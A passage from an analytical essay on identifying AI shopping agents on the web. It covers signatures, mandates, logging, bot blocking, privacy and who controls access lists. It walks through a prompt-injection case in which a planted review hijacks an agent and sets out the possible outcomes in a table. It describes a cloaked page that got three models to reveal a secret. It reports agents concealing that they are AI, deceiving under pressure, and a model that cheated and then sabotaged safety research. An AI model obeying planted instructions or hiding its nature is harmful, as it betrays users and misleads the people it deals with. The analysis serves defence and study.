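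It would therefore be better for the first shop to report the thief to the operator, which can suspend the account everywhere. This works only if the operator acts promptly and somebody filters out false reports, which agents could write in bulk. If the agent runs on the thief's own computer, there may be no operator monitoring it. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the sites the agent visits could help make up for the lack of monitoring.

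Good records make these reports useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, the messages it passes on, and its intermediate results, under IDs that distinguish otherwise identical copies of an agent. An investigator could then reconstruct how a bad order came about.

An agent's own log is weak evidence if the shop disputes it, though. *Get In, Decide, Prove* examined four large merchants' sites in September 2026 and found that none had signed its offer, and that before a purchase the agent's record was the only evidence of the terms on display. Payment protocols sign the transaction, but the signature doesn't show that the agent had good grounds for accepting it.

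Records also don't determine who is liable. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. *Risks and Controls* suggests that the parties agree in advance who is responsible for what, so that they don't have to look for a single culprit afterwards.

These gains are plausible, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether sites stop signed agents faster than unsigned ones or recover more of their losses.

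### When a hijacked agent signs correctly

A prompt injection makes an agent do something other than what the user wanted, and no signature verifies that the agent's actions match the user's wishes. Suppose the user has signed the earlier mandate for one pair of shoes from shop.example at no more than $120, and an attacker has posted a review there containing instructions for AI agents. The agent reads the review and follows the instructions.

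The operator's software then signs the request as designed, and the signature is valid because the request did come from the operator. If the signature also covers a digest of the order, it guarantees that nobody has altered the order since it was signed, but the order is still the one the attacker wanted.

Whether anything catches the attack depends on what the planted text made the agent do:

| The hijacked agent | Signature | Mandate | What could catch it |
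|---|---|---|---|
| Orders six pairs | Valid | Fails on quantity | The shop's check of the mandate |
| Orders the $112 pair for delivery to the attacker | Valid | Passes, because it gives no delivery address | A mandate with an address, or fraud screening that questions a new one |
| Buys a poor $119 pair | Valid | Passes | The user, if she reviews the cart |
| Enters her card number at a fake shop | Valid | The fake shop doesn't check it | Keeping the card number away from the agent |
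| Sends her past orders to the attacker | Valid | Doesn't apply, because there is no purchase | A session that can't open past orders |

The second row is the most worrying because the mandate looked complete until someone considered delivery. An attacker can take their time finding such a gap, then use it against every agent that reads the review.

The operator could add what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer, which monitors the agent's actions and lets a person step in. It might hold any order to a new address until the user approves it. This would work well if such holds were rare, but Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore alerts that are too frequent or complicated.

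Identification is more useful after the attack. A shop that finds the review can tell the operator. The operator can then search its logs for other agents that read the review, and cancel any orders that haven't shipped. If the agents had looked like anonymous Chrome browsers, the shop wouldn't know whom to tell. Chan and colleagues also discuss rollbacks, which are standard ways of undoing an agent's actions. These might require an auditor to certify that someone had hijacked the agent. They add that easy refunds could make developers and users careless, and suggest that users pay a premium or part of the loss.

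### The agents that won't sign

Criminals have no reason to sign their agents' requests with a name that can be traced to them. They can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own hardware and make the agent look like an ordinary browser. Many honest people also run such agents and won't set up signing keys for them. The burden of identification therefore falls on cooperative agents, which become the easiest to block.

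Suppose a shop's bot detection spots 1,000 agents in a day, of which 950 are shopping for customers and 50 are testing stolen cards. Of the 950, 600 sign their requests. If the shop blocks all signed agents, it loses 600 customers and stops none of the thieves. If it lets them through with light checks, it can concentrate on the other 400, of which 12.5% are testing stolen cards, compared with 5% of the whole group. In this example, signing makes the shop safer only if the shop admits signed agents.

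Thieves would then start signing too, under newly registered domains. Email providers already face this problem. They check a signature that ties each message to the domain it came from, but spammers can sign correctly for domains of their own. Providers therefore also look at how a domain has behaved, which puts honest newcomers with no history at a disadvantage.

Certificates of good conduct may not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues describe how a company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. The least trustworthy sites have the most reason to seek a certificate, so a registry that admits agents on their own word could likewise attract the least trustworthy agents.

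### What a recognised agent gets to see

A site that recognises an agent can refuse it, mislead it or charge it more. There is good evidence that sites refuse agents, but only a small demonstration of misleading them with hostile text and only anecdotes about higher prices.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared news sites' responses to a visitor named Anthropic-AI and to a control visitor. It excluded sites whose response to the control visitor changed between the first and last visits. Among reputable news sites, 18.0% appeared to block the named visitor, compared with 10.2% of misinformation sites. A research assistant using this name would therefore lose access to a larger share of reputable sites than of misinformation sites. Some sites may have blocked the visitor because it wasn't on Anthropic's network, in which case a valid signature would have helped.

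*Get In, Decide, Prove* tested agents that identified themselves on the sites of four large merchants. Three of the sites refused these agents on the pages with offers but served an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser. The study then visited the home pages of 555 merchants with a simple download program and an automated browser, both of which identified themselves by name. At 18.9% of the sites, neither could read the page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

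These figures show what an unknown, unsigned agent may encounter, but they don't show that sites refused it because it identified itself as an agent. The study sent no undeclared visitor to the 555 sites for comparison, and the assistant in the ordinary browser differed from the others in several ways. Sending signed requests to the same sites would show how much of the problem verification solves.

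The evidence on hostile text comes from *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), which describes a small internal website with two versions of one page. People saw ordinary software documentation. When the server detected an AI agent, it sent a page containing a request for a secret stored on the user's machine. Zychlinski tested this on one coding tool with three models from 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and all three revealed the secret.

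The paper doesn't report how many times he ran the test, which involved no shopping agents, so it is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work today. The text itself fooled the models, and it might have done so on a page that everyone could see. Recognizing the models made it possible to show the text only to them, so a person who checked the page would have found nothing wrong.

Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human traffic. That would make such attacks harder to target, but honest sites would also struggle to identify agents. He also recommends treating everything on a page as untrusted and keeping it away from the part of the agent that makes plans, which protects the user without hiding the agent.

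Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether shops quote recognised agents different prices. Nottingham reports anecdotal evidence that some sites withhold commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from bots. In *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*, McKenna (2025) says that some sites feed unwanted bots false data, but she gives no examples and has an interest in the matter because she runs Sequentum, a company that collects web data. Shops might have a motive to raise prices for agents, since the average agent order on Forter's network this season was more than twice the average direct purchase, but it is unclear whether any do.

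*Private Again* (2026) argues that agents will make price discrimination harder, because a seller needs to know a customer's location, past purchases or likely background to set a personal price, and an agent can withhold all of these. The agent can still identify its operator, since a signature from Meta reveals to the shop only which assistant the customer chose. The protection ends when the agent logs in to the customer's account.

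Detecting such treatment requires comparing what an agent sees with what a person sees. A user can do this for one pair of shoes by opening the page herself. Checking a thousand shops would require software that the shops mistook for a person, and a rule that every automated visitor must identify itself would forbid that.

### What identity reveals about users

If an agent uses the same ID on every site, its activity can be linked into a record of its user's life, including her shopping, reading and medical appointments. Chan and colleagues warn that if such records leaked, attackers could use them to identify valuable targets. Attackers could also learn which sites someone's agent visits most and plant prompt injections there.

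Identity binding has wider drawbacks even when only authorized parties can see the names. Chan and colleagues mention that less anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and endanger people whom others want to find. An employee who sends an agent to read about reporting fraud may not trust the authorized parties to open the record only for good reasons. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding won't suit every use of agents.

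Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and say that an agent meant to stay anonymous should use something else. That is a fair answer while signing is voluntary, but if large sites begin to require it, such an agent will have no alternative.

### Who decides which agents get in?

EFF opposes part of the working group's plan for this reason. In June 2026 it said that protecting sites from overly aggressive bots was a positive goal, but that signatures would also let sites block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't afford licences could lose access to public pages. EFF also worries about the effect on accessibility tools and investigations of governments.

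McKenna raised a similar objection with the working group in November 2025, predicting that sites would block their "opponents". Her examples include Walmart and Amazon, which watch each other's prices, and the social network X and a campaign group that studies hate speech on it. She would instead let anyone read public data and regulate how they use it.

Researchers already lose access to some websites, even without a signature requirement. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) visited 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups and was blocked by 7% to 15% of them, depending on the set-up. It attributed 82% of the blocks to bot detection. It also found that 83% of the measurement papers it surveyed didn't report such losses, so their readers can't tell which sites are missing. A signature might get a well-known university's crawler past some of these blocks, but it would help an unknown student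 less.

Critics worry as much about who keeps the lists as about the signature. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls signatures the right building block but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To be verified, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes it from the list if its traffic dries up. These rules keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but a new agent may need to be verified before it can get enough traffic to qualify.

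Anonymous tokens raise the same question about issuers. Critics of PACT fear that a few large companies will decide which issuers are trusted, and that people and programs without an account at one of those companies will face more and more checks. The companies behind PACT already hold many of the accounts and devices that could back a token. Mozilla points out that the design allows many issuers, but it doesn't guarantee that sites will accept the small ones, and it includes no way to appeal an issuer's refusal.

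Meunier and Major, who wrote the standard, reply that the protocol itself has no gatekeeper, since an operator needs only a web address and a key. They also say that their document gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Both points are correct about the standard's text, but EFF is worried about what sites will do with it, and Meunier and Major leave those decisions to the sites.

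As Nottingham summarises the case for site owners, AI has brought an onslaught of automated traffic that justifies finer control over bots. Some bots also belong to companies more powerful than the sites they visit. EFF concedes that bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and that publishers have reason to fear for their income. Bandara and colleagues report that from July 2025 to January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers, which send readers to those sites.

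Sites can avoid much of the dispute by asking for identity only where they need it. Nottingham lists six things a site might want from bot authentication. Four are largely uncontroversial: limiting excessive traffic, auditing how bots behave, separating bots from people in visitor statistics, and recognising services the site has hired. The other two, controlling which bots may enter and showing bots different content, cause nearly all the argument. A site can limit excessive traffic by judging a bot's behaviour, without knowing who runs it. Cloudflare similarly says a site should ask whether traffic is an attack, or whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the readers it sends.

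No one has shown that signatures have led sites to shut out researchers or archives, as EFF predicts, partly because so few visitors sign. But sites have incentives to do so. Yelp already sells access to agents, Amazon already blocks its rivals' agents, and identifying agents reliably would make both easier. Leaving the standard unfinished wouldn't prevent this, since sites can still block by IP address, which does more harm to bystanders. Blocking would just remain less precise, which helps both researchers and thieves.

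### Does rewarding disclosure make agents more honest?

The operator decides whether its agent signs its requests. Nottingham says that bots have an incentive to identify themselves so that sites will let them in, but that incentive exists only where sites do let them in. Perplexity declined to have its agent send a label that Amazon would have used to block it, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most of the 30 agents it examined don't disclose by default that they are AI.

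*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires people to label content they made with AI. In the model, viewers think less of labelled content and the platform doesn't catch everyone who leaves the label off, so creators have a reason to hide their use of AI. An agent is in much the same position if it loses access when it identifies itself and is hard to detect when it doesn't. This is only an analogy, but it fits what operators have done so far.

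*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents say what they are and who they act for, and that platforms in return normally let them do whatever their users may do. Platforms would also have to disclose which agents they block, so that users could go elsewhere. This gives agent operators a reason to identify their agents, but it also requires them to reveal the user, which seems excessive for a task like comparing shoes.

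The AI model has choices of its own to make about disclosure. A form may ask whether a person is filling it in, or a shop's employee may ask in a chat. The evidence shows that a model's answer depends heavily on its instructions:

- *RealityTest* (2026) found that models acknowledged being AI in 75% to 91% of conversations when they had no special instructions, and in 3% to 27% when told not to reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from close to 90% to below 5% after a one-sentence instruction.
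- *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that an ordinary role, such as a named woman of twenty, cut the rate from almost 100% to under 50% for most of the text models it tested.
- *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gave models the role of a neurosurgeon, and 22.7% of their answers disclosed. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%.

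An operator can therefore get much more disclosure from its agent by asking for it specifically. But these studies tested conversations and instructions, not what a model does when being truthful would mean losing access to a page.

*Trilemma* (2026) comes closer, because it puts agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflict, and the pressure builds as the task goes on. It reports that these conflicts often lead agents to deceive others or reveal private information. But the agents' task is to coordinate with other agents, so the result may not apply when a website blocks an agent.

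Websites' access rules may affect whether agents learn to disclose that they are AIs, though this is still conjecture. Suppose an agent that says it is an AI gets into 70% of shops and one that passes for a person gets into 95%. Suppose also that both complete every purchase once they are in, and that training gives a reward of 1 for each completed purchase and nothing otherwise. An agent that conceals that it is an AI then receives 0.25 more reward per task on average, so reinforcement learning will favour concealment even though nobody set out to teach it. If the two percentages were swapped, reinforcement learning would favour disclosure.

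A model trained on the friendlier shops would disclose that it is an agent more often, but it might have learned only that disclosure is rewarded, and it could stop disclosing where it isn't. Concealment might also spread to other situations. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research, but its paper didn't test whether agents hide that they are AI.

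Researchers could test both possibilities by training two copies of a model on the same errands, one on sites that admit agents that disclose they are agents and the other on sites that refuse them. They would then send both copies to unfamiliar sites, where the answer doesn't affect access, and ask each copy what it is. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.
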